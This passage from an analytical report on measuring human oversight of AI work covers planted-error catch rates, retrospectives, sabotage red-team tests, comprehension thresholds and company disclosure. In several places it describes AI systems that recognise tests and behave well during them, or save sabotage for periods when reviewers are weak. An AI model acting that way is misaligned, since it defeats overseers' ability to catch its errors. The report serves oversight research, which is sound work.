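Reviewers have to be well above the standard to have a good chance of passing. A reviewer whose true catch rate is exactly 99% has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 planted errors, while one whose rate is 99.9% has about a 74% chance. Showing that a reviewer falls short takes far less evidence, because a reviewer with a 99% catch rate would miss three or more of 20 planted errors only about once in 1,000 tests.

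With one planted error in every 200 requests and 600 requests a week, one reviewer would take about two years to see 300 planted errors and 19 years to see 3,000. A company can therefore test a 99.9% catch rate only for a team. But if 60 reviewers each see the same 50 planted errors, the company has 3,000 results from only 50 different errors. If reviewers tend to catch or miss the same errors, a perfect score shows only that the team would miss fewer than about 6% (3/50) of new ones.

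The guarantee does not hold if real errors differ from planted ones. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of the kinds of error the company knows how to plant, but only 20% of other kinds, which make up a fifth of real errors. They would then catch only about 83% of real errors, and the company could not discover this by planting more errors of the kinds it already knows.

It also no longer holds if the AI system can tell when it is being tested or when reviewers are weak. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of errors during the first nine-tenths of the day and 60% in the last tenth. Their average is 91.5%, but a system that saves its sabotage for the end of the day faces a catch rate of 60%. A system that recognises tests could also behave well during them. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), the most advanced models increasingly recognise evaluations and adjust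 their behaviour.

### Measuring oversight in working companies

Companies that keep better records can check planted errors against real ones. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight separately. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for companies that use AI to develop AI. Several help track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

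One measure is the oversight effectiveness retrospective. A company takes random samples of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and records:

- whether a person reviewed each item, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped;
- what defects the item had and how severe they were;
- whether the defects came to light during review, after review but before use, or after use began.

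For each level of oversight and severity, the company then reports the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find.

Suppose reviewers stop 60 real errors among 100,000 actions. Auditors then examine a random tenth of the approved actions and find four more errors, which suggests that reviewers missed about 40 in total. The catch rate for real errors is therefore about 60%, with a plausible range of 37% to 85%. If the same reviewers caught 95% of planted errors, the planted ones were too easy to spot. This estimate leaves out errors the auditors could not recognise.

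Retrospectives don't directly show how much review helps, because companies tend to review their riskiest work most closely. Closely reviewed code could have more defects than unreviewed code even if the review prevented many. Chan and colleagues add that people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and that some defects emerge only much later. Bodkin and colleagues object that these records lag behind events, and that the proposal doesn't set a level at which a company should stop.

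Chan and colleagues also propose testing oversight with deliberate attacks. The company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results in a copy of its working environment, then measures what share of the attempts its oversight detects. The company doesn't have to wait for real sabotage, but the copy may be unrealistic, and the test can't show whether the system would attempt sabotage without instructions.

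Bodkin and colleagues think the proposal emphasises automatic monitors over human understanding. The company could measure how much people contribute by recording whether a monitor or a person caught each attempt, and by switching off the monitor for some attempts in the test environment.

### Testing understanding and power

Catch rates can stay high while reviewers lose the knowledge they need to handle an unusual failure. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding a person needs to oversee AI in a particular role. To meet it, an overseer must be able to check whether an output is correct, not just plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop or call for help. In their view, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

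One recommendation is to test people periodically without AI help. A developer might diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might review a chart containing planted errors. If people fail, the employer should redesign the system, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. Comprehension audits apply a similar idea to whole teams.

Lin and colleagues also predict that oversight will often collapse suddenly once understanding drops below the threshold, instead of declining steadily. Researchers could check this with the experiment's monthly tests by comparing each reviewer's score without AI with the share of unusual errors that person catches. They would have to follow individuals, because if each reviewer's oversight collapsed in a different month, the team's average would still decline smoothly. Lin and colleagues support the prediction mainly with argument,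 and leave each field to specify its own threshold.

An overseer who understands the problem must also be able to change the outcome. If reviewers notice and object to 90% of errors, but only half of their objections stop the action in time, they prevent 45% of the errors. A test that ends when the reviewer presses "refuse" would put the figure at 90%. Officials in the Robodebt scheme noticed problems, but their objections had little effect.

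Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with practical tests. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. In a practical test, people monitor a system for a set time, and examiners check whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override them correctly. Such tests need research expertise, their results may not carry over to other settings, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a practical test when a checklist leaves doubt.

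To test reviewers' power, researchers could track whether the actions they refused went ahead anyway, how long those actions took to stop, and whether a manager overruled the reviewer. Researchers should plant some errors in projects with urgent deadlines, where managers have most reason to ignore an objection. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) treats overseers' understanding of the system and their power over it as assets to protect from attack, so drills could also check whether overseers can still see and stop the system when their usual tools fail.

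EDPS (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, judges oversight by its effect on outcomes, as Gaube and colleagues do. The most direct way to measure this effect is to randomly assign low-risk work to review or no review and compare the resulting harm. The comparison also includes harm from mistakes that reviewers introduce. Leaving database deletions unreviewed for an experiment would be irresponsible, so companies would still need planted errors to test oversight of those.

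### What companies would have to disclose

Outside researchers can recruit reviewers and plant errors for them to catch, but only AI companies have records of their own internal oversight. They know how many actions each reviewer handles, how long the reviews take, which refusals managers overturn, and which approved actions later cause trouble. They also know which actions their agents may take without approval.

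Some companies have begun to publish related figures. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI led 26% of its research and development work, completing most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. OpenAI has published how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. These figures don't measure whether staff understand the work, and neither company has proposed levels that would trigger limits on automation.

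Without such disclosures, outsiders would see little of this. In *Research acceleration the view inside OpenAI*, a member of the team that released OpenAI's data wrote that AI's contribution to its own development would by default be visible only inside a few companies, and asked others to publish too. From August to October 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews, according to the website Globaia. Evaluators could also study human oversight with the same kind of access.

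Chan and colleagues rate retrospectives as moderately to highly sensitive because the results could reveal poor oversight. They suggest that companies share some measures only with auditors or key government officials.

A safety case that relies on human reviewers would have to report:

- who reviews which actions, with what information, workload and power to stop them;
- catch rates and false-alarm rates, with their margins of error, for each kind of error and for the weakest shifts as well as on average;
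- the catch rate for errors that the automatic monitors miss;
- how planted errors compare with the real errors that later audits find;
- how often an objection stops the action in time;
- how these figures change over months of ordinary work.

The last item matches a recommendation in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) that safety cases report measurements over time under realistic working conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that a safety case should justify how long it remains valid and explain what behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are working to improve some of the abilities the case assumes a model lacks.

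A demanding test could be hard to finish within that time limit. If 50 reviewers each handled 600 requests a week, and one request in every 200 contained a planted error, they would need 20 weeks to encounter 3,000 planted errors. If the company replaced its model every four months, a new model with new kinds of error would arrive before the test of the old one was complete.
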